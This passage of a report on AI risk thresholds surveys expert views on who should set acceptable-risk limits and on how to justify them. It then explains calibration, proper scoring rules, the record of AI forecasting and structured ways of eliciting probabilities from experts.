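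| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| *Risk thresholds should be based on ...* | |
| surveys of what diverse experts find acceptable | 0.63 |
| thresholds from other industries | 0.61 |
| cost-benefit analyses | 0.59 |
| the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
| *Thresholds should be set by ...* | |
| panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others | 1.08 |
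| governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants were much surer about who should set thresholds than about how to justify them. They gave three methods of justification almost equal, lukewarm support. Those methods could produce very different thresholds, because industrial limits vary widely and the results of cost-benefit calculations depend heavily on risk aversion. Two experts who rated every statement identically might therefore still want limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

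Participants supported having a level above which risk is unacceptable (average score 1.25) and separate limits for different kinds of harm (1.22). They were less keen on expressing thresholds in numbers (0.62), and 32 percent neither agreed nor disagreed with that statement, the largest neutral share for any of the 98 statements. The average was 0.00 on whether unreliable risk estimates rule out a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing any system that exceeds a risk threshold, which means participants were either split or indifferent.

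None of this shows that experts think AI needs thresholds. Schuett and colleagues note that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and that 98 statements about thresholds may have given participants the impression that they were. Some participants raised doubts anyway. At a meeting where the organisers presented early results, summarised by the OECD (2025), participants said that a threshold makes most sense where risk rises steeply past a certain point, as it does with a car's speed.

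Views also differed by sector. Participants from outside the private sector mildly favoured deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.70 on average), while those from the private sector were neutral (−0.08). Only about a fifth of the participants who named a sector came from the private sector, but private companies would have to apply the method.

### Why stated limits differ

People who share the same values can still state very different limits if they expect different benefits. Suppose that leading in AI would lower the chance of some other disaster, such as a war, that would kill as many people as an AI catastrophe. Call this reduction *q*. Call the value of all other benefits *b*, and the loss from a catastrophe *L*, measured in the same units. The largest acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe is then

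p = q + b/L.

Two officials who care only about saving lives, so that *b* is zero, could still set very different limits on AI risk because they disagree about the causes of war. One might believe that losing the lead to China would add 3 percentage points to the chance of a war that kills 10 million people, and accept a 3 percent risk from AI. The other might think it would add only 0.1 points, and accept 0.1 percent, a limit thirty times lower. A historian might persuade either official to change their limit without any discussion of ethics.

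The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues shows signs of such disagreement. Some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others wanted to shift resources towards arms control. Fifty-four percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. IST's question mentioned the benefits of leadership without specifying them, so each respondent had to supply their own *q* and *b*.

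A person's values enter the formula through *b/L*, which is how much income, medical progress or national power they would weigh against 10 million deaths. People may also care about who is harmed and who benefits. Americans would get most of the benefits of American leadership, but the deaths could occur anywhere, and IST asked only people based in the United States.

Some people reject the trade altogether, perhaps because they believe nobody is entitled to impose a risk of mass death on others for economic or strategic gain, however small the risk. IST's question had no answer that clearly expressed this view. They could choose "below 1 percent", alongside people who would accept 0.9 percent, or say they were too uncertain, alongside people who had no settled view. Their refusal makes sense as a rule about what people may do to each other, and such rules usually ban actions. A literal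 limit of zero risk would be impossible to meet, though, because even abandoning AI research leaves some chance that somebody else continues it.

Respondents agreed much more about bans than about probabilities. Ninety-six percent said only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said AI should not control nuclear command systems autonomously. Smaller majorities wanted to ban autonomous military action (70 percent), autonomous cyber operations (67 percent) and AI mass surveillance (52 percent). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that the more urgent question may be which actions to forbid "regardless of the odds".

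They are probably right that bans are easier to agree on, but part of the contrast comes from the questions. IST asked people to weigh catastrophic risk against the benefits of leadership, whereas someone can support a ban without considering what they would give up. Support was lowest for bans on tools that many agencies would like to use. Bans also leave much of the risk unaddressed. A government could keep AI out of nuclear command and still have to decide whether a company may sell a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon.

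### Ways of asking for a limit

The simplest way to elicit a limit is to ask for a number or offer a set of ranges. This takes a minute, and an analyst can ask hundreds of people. But few people have thought about whether they would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and someone without a firm view may take the offered ranges as a hint about what is reasonable. The same person would then find 2 percent cautious if the lowest option is "below 1 percent", but reckless if the options run from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

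Experienced people also make mistakes when asked directly about probability. IST asked its respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of various advances in AI. These years must come in order, because an event cannot be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2040. Seventeen of the 111 respondents gave dates in an impossible order, and two more gave them in reverse.

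An analyst can ask experts to choose between two options instead of asking them for a number. One option might be an AI system that doubles the rate of medical discovery but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050, and the other a world without that system. The analyst raises the risk if the expert accepts the system and lowers it if the expert rejects it, until the expert finds it hard to choose. The risk at that point is the expert's limit for that benefit. Because the analyst specifies the harm, the period and the benefit, two experts who give different limits have at least answered the same question.

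However, choices depend heavily on wording. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 for certain, and the second had a one in three chance of saving everyone. Seventy-two percent chose the first. When the first programme was instead described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 percent of another group of students chose it. An analyst who asks experts about "the risk of catastrophe" may therefore get a different limit from one who asks about "the chance that all goes well".

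A third approach is to ask what someone would give up to reduce a risk. The analyst might offer a powerful AI model now with a 1 in 1,000 risk, or the same model after a delay with a 1 in 10,000 risk, and look for the longest delay the expert would accept. An answer of three years means the expert would wait up to that long to reduce the risk by 9 in 10,000. Such answers can help a company decide how long to spend on safeguards. However, people are often insensitive to scale, and may give up nearly as much to prevent 1,000 deaths as to prevent 100,000. They also tend to demand much more for accepting a new risk than they would give up to remove an equal risk they already face. Experts who object to trading lives against other things may refuse to answer, and if the analyst discards their responses, the average will make the group look more permissive than it is.

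An organiser can also bring together a panel that hears evidence, questions specialists and debates a limit before settling on one. A panel has time to notice that 1 percent a year and 1 percent by 2050 are very different limits, and its members can explain why they refuse to make a trade-off. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues liked an arrangement close to this one best. A panel's results depend on who is invited and who writes the briefing. A confident member can dominate, and a group that already leans one way may lean further after the discussion.

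No single method is reliable enough to use alone, but an analyst can use two and check whether the results agree. For example, an expert might state a limit of 1 percent by 2050, then reject a system with a 0.1 percent risk even though it would bring every benefit the expert had in mind. These answers imply limits at least ten times apart. The analyst can point this out and ask the expert which answer to revise. If the expert cannot decide, the analyst should record a range from 0.1 to 1 percent.

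### Whether experts should set the limit

One reason to ask experts is that the formula above depends on what AI leadership would prevent, what safeguards would cost and how bad a catastrophe would be. Nobody can state a sensible limit without some idea of all three, and experts know more about them. Schuett and colleagues report that some participants doubted whether the public, including the people most exposed to AI risks, had enough technical knowledge to contribute much. On average, participants rated public input at 0.66 and input from academic and research institutions at 1.43.

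IST's respondents might have a different claim, based on their jobs. Mauro quotes IST's chief executive, who stressed that they are the people who actually have to make these decisions. A serving official may have authority to accept a risk on the public's behalf, but that authority comes from an office with legal limits and accountability. A retired general or an academic in the same survey may know just as much but doesn't have that authority.

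Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call for democratic deliberation about acceptable levels of harm. They define a threshold as the risk that people are willing to withstand, so specialists cannot set it for everyone. Some experts at the OECD meeting also called risk tolerance a normative matter.

The foreword to the IST survey describes how, in 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and then decide whether to go ahead. Compton was well qualified to judge the odds, but because the project was secret, the billions of people who would have died had no say in what odds were acceptable.

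Experts can also have interests of their own. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds (1.54) and that AI companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). People who have spent their careers on national security may value strategic leadership more than most of those who would share the risk. A numerical limit can hide such preferences, a point that participants in a discussion at the AI Action Summit made about probabilistic thresholds, according to the OECD's summary.

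The arguments for expertise are good reasons to have experts inform the choice of a limit, but much weaker reasons to let them make it. Specialists can work out the expected deaths, product delays and costs under each candidate limit, and a panel or legislature can then choose one. Experts would also have to state the benefits they were assuming, which would show which disagreements more evidence could settle.

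When a regulator surveys experts about their limits, averaging the answers would be a mistake. If half of a group would accept 0.1 percent and half would accept 20 percent, the average is about 10 percent, a hundred times what half of them would tolerate. A better way to handle disagreement among experts, suggested by one participant at the OECD meeting, is to publish the whole distribution of opinions instead of seeking a consensus. For risk limits, the distribution should include the people who refused to name a limit, along with their reasons.

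## What it means for a probability to be calibrated

The usual way to test an expert's risk estimates against events is to check their calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies of the events. If a forecaster is calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10 percent probability will happen.

For an unknown quantity, such as the number of cyberattacks next year, experts usually give a credible interval, a range they believe contains the true value with a stated probability. An expert's hit rate is the share of these ranges that contain the true value. Someone who gives 90 percent intervals should have a hit rate of about 90 percent. A rate of 60 percent over many questions means the ranges are too narrow, which researchers call overconfidence, and a rate of 100 percent means they are wider than necessary.

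### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose it rains on 30 of the next 100 days, and Ann says "30 percent" every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben says 60 percent on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 60 days he says 10 percent, and it rains on 6. Ben is as well calibrated as Ann and much more useful, because he can tell likely rain from unlikely rain. Forecasters call this ability resolution. Cara says 20 percent before every wet day and 10 percent before every dry one. She separates the days perfectly but is badly calibrated, since it always rains when she says 20 percent.

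Cara's forecasts are easy to correct, because anyone who has seen her record can read "20 percent" as rain. Adjusting Ann's forecasts can't make them more informative. An expert who gave each of 1,000 AI models a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster would, like Ann, be calibrated if one of them did, but would give a regulator no reason to hold back that model rather than any other.

### Scores that reward honest forecasts

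A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they actually believe. The best known is the Brier score, (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Over the 100 days, Ann averages 0.21, Cara 0.20 and Ben 0.15, so the score depends on both calibration and resolution.

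To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. If the event happens, the loss is (1 − *p*)², and if not, it is *p*². The expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero when the forecaster reports *q*, and any other report makes it positive and so increases the penalty.

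Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If an organiser scored forecasts by the absolute difference between *p* and *x*, the expected loss would be *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*). When *q* is below one half, this loss is smallest at *p* = 0, so experts would learn to give every rare accident a probability of zero.

The logarithmic score is also proper. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the score is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. The Brier loss on one question is at most 1, but the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite loss, which later forecasts cannot offset.

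Both rules reward honesty only if the forecaster cares about the average score. When a tournament has a single prize for first place, exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of winning, because an extreme forecast that turns out right scores better than more moderate, honest ones.

### Tiny probabilities barely affect the score

Suppose the true probability of an accident is 0.1 percent and an expert reports 1 percent. The error adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to the expected Brier loss, the same as reporting 50.9 percent for an event with a 50 percent chance. Over 1,000 questions like the accident one, the extra loss totals 0.081, about the same as from one report of 78 percent for heads on a fair coin. But if the accident would kill 10 million people, the error raises the estimate of expected deaths from 10,000 to 100,000.

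| Report, when the true probability is 0.1 percent | Extra expected Brier loss | Extra expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |

The logarithmic score is more sensitive, but it can penalize a large underestimate less than a smaller overestimate. If the true probability of an accident is 1 in 1,000, an expert who reports 1 in a million, a thousand times too low, loses slightly less on average than one who reports 1 percent, ten times too high. The first expert's large penalty comes all at once, when an accident happens. On every other question, that expert scores better than one who honestly reports 1 in 1,000, and will probably be ahead after a few dozen questions.

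People are bad at judging very low probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. A good Brier score on everyday questions is therefore almost no evidence that an expert can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

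### How much a clean record can support

To support a probability of 1 in 10,000 from trial data instead of expert judgment, an operator would need about 30,000 trials without harm. The arithmetic is the same as for years without an accident, provided the trials are independent. After *n* independent trials without harm, the 95 percent upper bound is about 3/*n*. This bound is the highest probability still compatible with the record at the 95 percent confidence level.

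One accident in the series raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the operator then needs about 47,000 trials. A system also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true risk is 1 in 20,000 per trial, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without an accident. For a 90 percent chance, it would have to be nearly 30 times safer than the limit requires.

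Testers can put 30,000 harmful requests to a model's filter, provided the requests are not all variants of a few. But a model's release can't be repeated thousands of times, and a regulator who waits to see whether a catastrophe happens learns very little. Suppose the limit on the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year and the true risk is 1 in 100. There is still a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. A regulator who initially thought the two figures equally likely would still give the higher one almost 48 percent after those ten years. Only a catastrophe would change the regulator's estimate much, and by then the limit would have failed in its purpose.

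Analysts could instead pool experts' forecasts of many different rare events. If the experts are calibrated, about ten of every 10,000 events they give a probability of 1 in 1,000 should happen. But most of those events would be things like floods and equipment failures, so the result would apply to AI only if people who are calibrated about such events are also calibrated about AI.

### How overconfident experts are

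People's 90 percent intervals typically contain the truth only about half the time, according to Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2008). They asked information technology professionals and university students about both the technology industry and the university, so that each group knew more about one of the subjects. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, which should have made them contain it more often, but they were also narrower. The two effects cancelled out, so experts were about as overconfident as novices.

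Expertise helped more in the survey reported in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* Participants gave 75 percent intervals for four outcomes, so a calibrated person's intervals would contain three of them on average. The 93 experts' intervals contained an average of 1.82, a hit rate of 46 percent, and the 1,459 non-experts' intervals contained 0.49, or 12 percent. Only 20 experts got exactly three right, but if the outcomes were independent, even a perfectly calibrated person would do so only 42 percent of the time. The outcomes also concerned the same pandemic, so an expert who misjudged how fast it would spread could have missed all four.

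Some analysts try to limit overconfidence by asking experts for less extreme ranges. *Health Opportunity Costs*, which questioned clinicians and policy specialists, used 80 percent intervals because these usually show less overconfidence. This is sensible when a decision depends on the middle of the range, but a safety decision more often depends on the far end, where a harm is worse than nearly everyone expects.

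It is much harder to tell whether one expert is overconfident. Analysts often include seed questions, whose answers they know and the expert does not, and some give more weight to the experts who do well on them. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, point out that analysts usually ask fewer than 20 seed questions. If an expert's 90 percent intervals are perfectly calibrated, the chance that exactly 9 out of 10 contain the true answer is 39 percent. With 50 questions, the chance that exactly 45 do is 18 percent. If an analyst requires an exact match, asking more questions therefore makes a well-calibrated expert less likely to pass.

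Dharmarathne and colleagues prefer a test that presumes the expert is miscalibrated until the answers show that the true hit rate is close to the stated one, for example within 5 percentage points. On a standard approximation, an expert whose 90 percent intervals are perfectly calibrated would have to answer about 300 questions for an 80 percent chance of passing. Ten questions are still enough to expose gross overconfidence. If an expert's "90 percent" intervals contain the truth half the time, the chance that at least nine of the ten contain it is about 1 percent. If they contain it 70 percent of the time, the chance is 15 percent, and the analyst may well mistake the expert for a calibrated one.

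### Training, and whether it carries over

Calibration training usually consists of quiz questions. The trainee states a probability for each answer, sees how often the answers given "90 percent" were right, and adjusts. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people make 200 such judgements in each of 11 sessions. The participants improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came right after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

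A short calibration training session is well worth an expert's time, since most of the improvement comes from one round of feedback. Advocates of training believe that the benefit extends to the expert's own field. Even if it does, a quiz with two possible answers only gives practice with probabilities between 50 and 100 percent, and nobody gets prompt feedback on a probability of 1 in 10,000. Weather forecasters, who are known for well-calibrated rain forecasts, find out the next day whether it rained.

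Large collections of forecasts also suggest that calibration varies with the subject. Blizovsky (2026) reports in *Tel Aviv University Study* that a team led by Michael Gilead at the university analysed 1,014,122 forecasts in 12 subjects over a decade. The forecasts came from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, websites where crowds bet on events or predict them. On average, the probabilities were very close to how often the events happened, but they were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Kalshi with Polymarket, likewise warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences in calibration. A good overall record may partly reflect errors that cancel out, so someone who needs a forecast about one subject should look for the record on that subject.

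### How forecasters of AI have done

For AI, the most careful check comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in the risks under discussion and superforecasters, who have exceptional records in predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025.

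Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
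| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four errors are closer to a single mistake, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have made all of them. The participants were not simply pessimistic about technology, because they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

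Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would also score well on questions about catastrophes until the first one occurred.

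Todd (2026) found the same bias in a later, less formal review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but still predicted that AI would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent in September.

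The largest miss was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027, and reports that it seems to have done so in September 2026.

Todd gives no Brier scores, and the review came out before some of the forecasts were due, which can distort measured calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 50 percent chance of happening by 2030. By 2026 two have happened, and the other eight are still open. Anyone who scores only the two settled questions will find that both events happened and conclude that the forecaster's probabilities were far too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows this effect in 2,018 Metaculus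 questions. Only 35 had settled early, but including them visibly changed the measured calibration.

This bias can affect forecasts of AI. By October 2026 it was certain that the forecast of 32 percent on FrontierMath was too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may be too high, but that could not be known until the end of the year. The Olympiad question asked in which year AI would win gold, so it would still be open if AI had not yet won. But the bias cannot explain a gap as large as the one between 32 and 94 percent. It also doesn't apply to forecasts that had come due, such as those of the share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected 4 percent, and the figure was 5.7 percent.

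At least one prominent forecast predicted faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked its first year of predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that actual progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75 percent. A forecaster who assumed that everyone underestimates AI progress would have shortened the scenario's timeline and made it less accurate.

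Forecasters have also begun to adjust. Todd reports forecasting more accurately after the end of 2025, having recognised that the faster trend of recent years was continuing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a standing panel of experts and superforecasters raised its expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. An analyst who now adjusts expert forecasts because past ones expected progress to be too slow may be correcting an error that the experts have already fixed.

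### From progress to catastrophe

It is tempting to trust the catastrophe estimates of whoever predicted AI progress best. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea on its tournament and found no support for it. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. (The estimates themselves come up later, with the attempts to make participants agree.)

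This is weak evidence that no link exists. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and so few questions give a noisy measure of anyone's skill, which would hide a modest correlation. Still, the result means that nobody can currently use the tournament to tell whose catastrophe estimates deserve most trust.

There is also a more basic reason for caution. Leaving aside disasters that less capable AI might cause, an estimate of catastrophe is roughly a product:

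P(catastrophe) = P(dangerous ability) × P(catastrophe, given that ability).

Benchmark forecasts test only the first factor, the probability that AI gains a dangerous capability. Suppose an expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be able to design a new pathogen by 2030, and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe if it could. The product is 0.2 percent. If AI gains the ability in 2027, the expert must raise the estimate to about 2 percent, ten times the original figure, even if their views on terrorists, laboratories and vaccines haven't changed. Benchmark results can't show whether that 2 percent is far too high or far too low.

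*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies two obstacles to using forecasting tournaments for existential risks: feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and good stand-ins for the distant outcome are hard to find. Ideally, a stand-in would be an event that happens within a year or two and is much more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. A jump in benchmark scores would be such an event for experts who think limited AI ability is the main barrier to catastrophe, but not for those who expect defences to improve just as fast. Two well-calibrated forecasters can therefore see the same score and still disagree as much as before.

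## Getting a probability from one expert

The probability an expert states depends on how the question is asked as well as on what the expert knows. Asking differently may shift the answer slightly, or by a factor of several hundred thousand, as happened in one survey about human extinction. Analysts have therefore developed standard ways of asking, some much better supported by evidence than others.

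### The steps of an interview

Suppose an AI company wants to know how much a new model would help criminals who use ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. An analyst might first draft the question "How likely is our model to help someone attack a hospital?" The expert would have to ask what counts as help, which hospitals the analyst means and over what period. Decision analysts check a question by imagining someone who knows the future. If that person would still need to ask for clarification, the question is too vague. A better version is "After we release this model, what percentage of criminal ransomware attacks on US hospitals in 2027 will make patient records unavailable for at least 24 hours?" The analyst must also define an attack, because a million identical emails from one group could count as one attack or a million.

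A question can remain ambiguous even after careful drafting. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but participants still read two of them, on coral bleaching and water temperature, in different ways, and their answers varied widely. Nobody could score a third question, on stranded turtles, because the method of recording strandings changed during the study. A question should therefore name the record that will be used to score the answers.

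Next, the expert reviews the evidence. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give their cybersecurity experts past success rates, incident reports and accounts of similar attacks. Hemming and colleagues gave less background information, because people tend to stay close to any figure they have just seen. A reasonable compromise is to give experts the record of past attacks but not other people's estimates for the new case.

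The analyst then asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, and asks what would have to happen for each extreme to come true. This order is meant to keep the expert from settling on a best guess, such as "3 percent", and then setting the extremes too close to it. The evidence that it helps is weak. In three experiments with 550 participants, people who gave a range first were hardly more accurate than people who gave a best guess first, and their ranges were no better calibrated. But starting with the extremes takes no extra effort, and it gets the expert to talk about unusual outcomes.

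Suppose the expert's range is 1 to 8 percent, the best guess is 3 percent, and the expert is 60 percent sure that the range contains the true value. The analyst can test the 60 percent with an urn bet like the earlier one about an accident, this time with 60 red balls out of 100. An expert who would rather bet on the urn than on the range is less than 60 percent sure. The analyst can test the best guess by restating it as a frequency, 30 successes in 1,000 attacks. If 30 sounds far too high to the expert, the expert should lower the guess.

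Bets take time, so an analyst may want to save them for the answers that matter most. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project that needed several thousand probabilities from specialists in oesophageal cancer. The specialists found many of the lotteries hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical, and the method was far too slow for so many questions.

Finally, the expert writes down the reasons for each number, as Murray and colleagues require. If the expert says 3 percent because they believe most hospitals keep offline backups, someone can later check whether that is true.

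### Five question formats

The table shows how an expert might express the same belief about ransomware attacks in five formats.

| Format | What the analyst asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct probability | What is the chance that more than 8 percent of attacks will succeed? | 20 percent |
| Quantiles | For which values is there a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance that the truth is lower? | 0.35, 3 and 20 percent |
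| Bisection | Which value is the truth equally likely to be above or below? Which values divide each half equally? | 3 percent, then 1.2 and 6.6 percent |
| Chips in bins | How would you spread 20 chips over these ranges? | 4 below 1 percent, 6 from 1 to 3, 6 from 3 to 8, 4 above 8 |
| Four-step question | What are the lowest and highest plausible values and your best guess? How sure are you that the range contains the truth? | 1, 8 and 3 percent; 60 percent sure |

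Asking an expert directly for a probability is quick, but gives them little help in choosing a number. The cancer specialists in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* first marked their answers on a line with only 0, 0.5 and 1 printed on it. They felt uncomfortable with the line, and seemed to space their marks so that they looked pleasing. The analysts also asked them to imagine 100 patients and say how many would show a symptom. This makes a probability more concrete, but 100 patients are too few to express a chance of 1 in 10,000.

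An analyst can fix a value and ask the expert for its probability, or fix a probability and ask for the corresponding value, called a quantile. The choice can affect the result. In surveys about the future of AI, researchers asked how likely human-level machines are by a given year tend to expect them later than researchers asked for the year that matches a given probability.

With bisection, the expert only has to judge when chances are equal, which most people find easier than judging a 5 percent chance. But the expert would need about ten halvings to reach an outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and an error in an early step affects all the later ones.

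By placing chips in bins, experts can see the shape of their beliefs and move chips until it looks right. With 20 chips, each represents 5 percent, so the expert cannot show a smaller chance. The bins cover every possible value, which may prompt people to consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore. In experiments where people gave a probability for every bin, their overconfidence fell and sometimes disappeared.

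### Rescaling a four-step answer

The four-step question modifies an older three-point question, in which the analyst fixes the confidence level at, say, 80 percent and the expert gives a matching range. In the four-step version, the expert chooses the range first and then states a confidence, which Murray and colleagues require to be between 50 and 100 percent. Some group protocols also use the four-step question.

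One expert may be 60 percent sure of a range and another 85 percent sure, so the analyst rescales both ranges to a standard confidence before comparing them. If *L*, *U* and *B* are the lowest value, the highest value and the best guess, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the standard, the new limits are

L* = B − (B − L) × S/C

U* = B + (U − B) × S/C.

For the ransomware expert, rescaling from 60 to 90 percent confidence multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0 percent, and the upper limit becomes 3 + 5 × 1.5 = 10.5 percent.

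The zero comes from stretching the range linearly; the expert never suggested that every attack might fail. At 95 percent confidence, the same method would put the lower limit below zero, which is impossible. Hemming and colleagues cut off such ranges at the nearest possible value and encourage experts to revise any range that no longer matches their beliefs.

The upper limit of 10.5 percent is a more serious problem for a safety case. Linear rescaling adds the same width for each extra point of confidence, as if values far from the best guess were as likely as values close to it. Most people think extreme values are less likely, so their ranges have to widen faster as confidence rises. If the expert's belief follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range is about 0.35 to 20 percent, as in the quantile row of the table. A company that could tolerate a success rate of up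 to 15 percent might feel safe with the linear range but not with the logarithmic one, although both come from the same four numbers.

Hemming and colleagues found that such choices made little difference to their experts' discussions, which were the main purpose of the rescaling. They also point out that the four-step question does not specify whether the best guess is an average, a midpoint or the most likely value, nor does it specify how the remaining probability divides between values above and below the range. An analyst who needs the probability of a value above the range can also ask, "If the truth is outside your range, how likely is it to be above 8 percent?"

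A range for a probability also needs a clear meaning. The percentage of attacks that succeed in a year has a true value, so a range either contains it or doesn't. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes asking people for a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the probability that a particular social science claim would replicate. A single claim either replicates or does not, so the result can't show whether a range of 40 to 70 percent contained the truth. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for an average success rate over many different attempts.

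### Anchoring, availability and overconfidence

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number already in mind, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

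Asking experts for reasons against an anchor reduces its effect on their estimates. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer found in 2000 that German car mechanics and dealers valued a used car much higher when someone had first suggested a high price. The effect was smaller when they also had to say what was wrong with the suggested price.

Murray and colleagues tested whether one cybersecurity expert would notice bad estimates. They gave him twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. One was the chance that attackers could run their software on a victim's machines, which they had raised from 50 to 85 percent. He called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60 percent. Murray and colleagues concluded that the review process works, but he knew in advance that some estimates might be false, and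 reviewers of real estimates get no such warning. It would also help to know how often he objected to the nine genuine estimates.

Availability is the tendency to judge something common or likely because examples come easily to mind. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, from 1973, people heard a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, with the sexes reversed in others. Of the 99 people who judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Similarly, an expert who has just read a detailed account of a break-in by AI agents may overestimate how common such attacks are.

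The usual remedy is to begin with a base rate, or how often similar events have happened. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 on a training course for political forecasters, which took less than an hour and included advice on base rates. Over four years of tournaments, trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 percent better than untrained ones. The course covered several techniques, so base rates may account for only part of the improvement. There is also no base rate for a harm that has never happened.

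Researchers have tried harder to correct overconfidence than any other bias. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* lists attempts such as feedback, training, rewards for accuracy, warnings about the bias and splitting the task into smaller parts.

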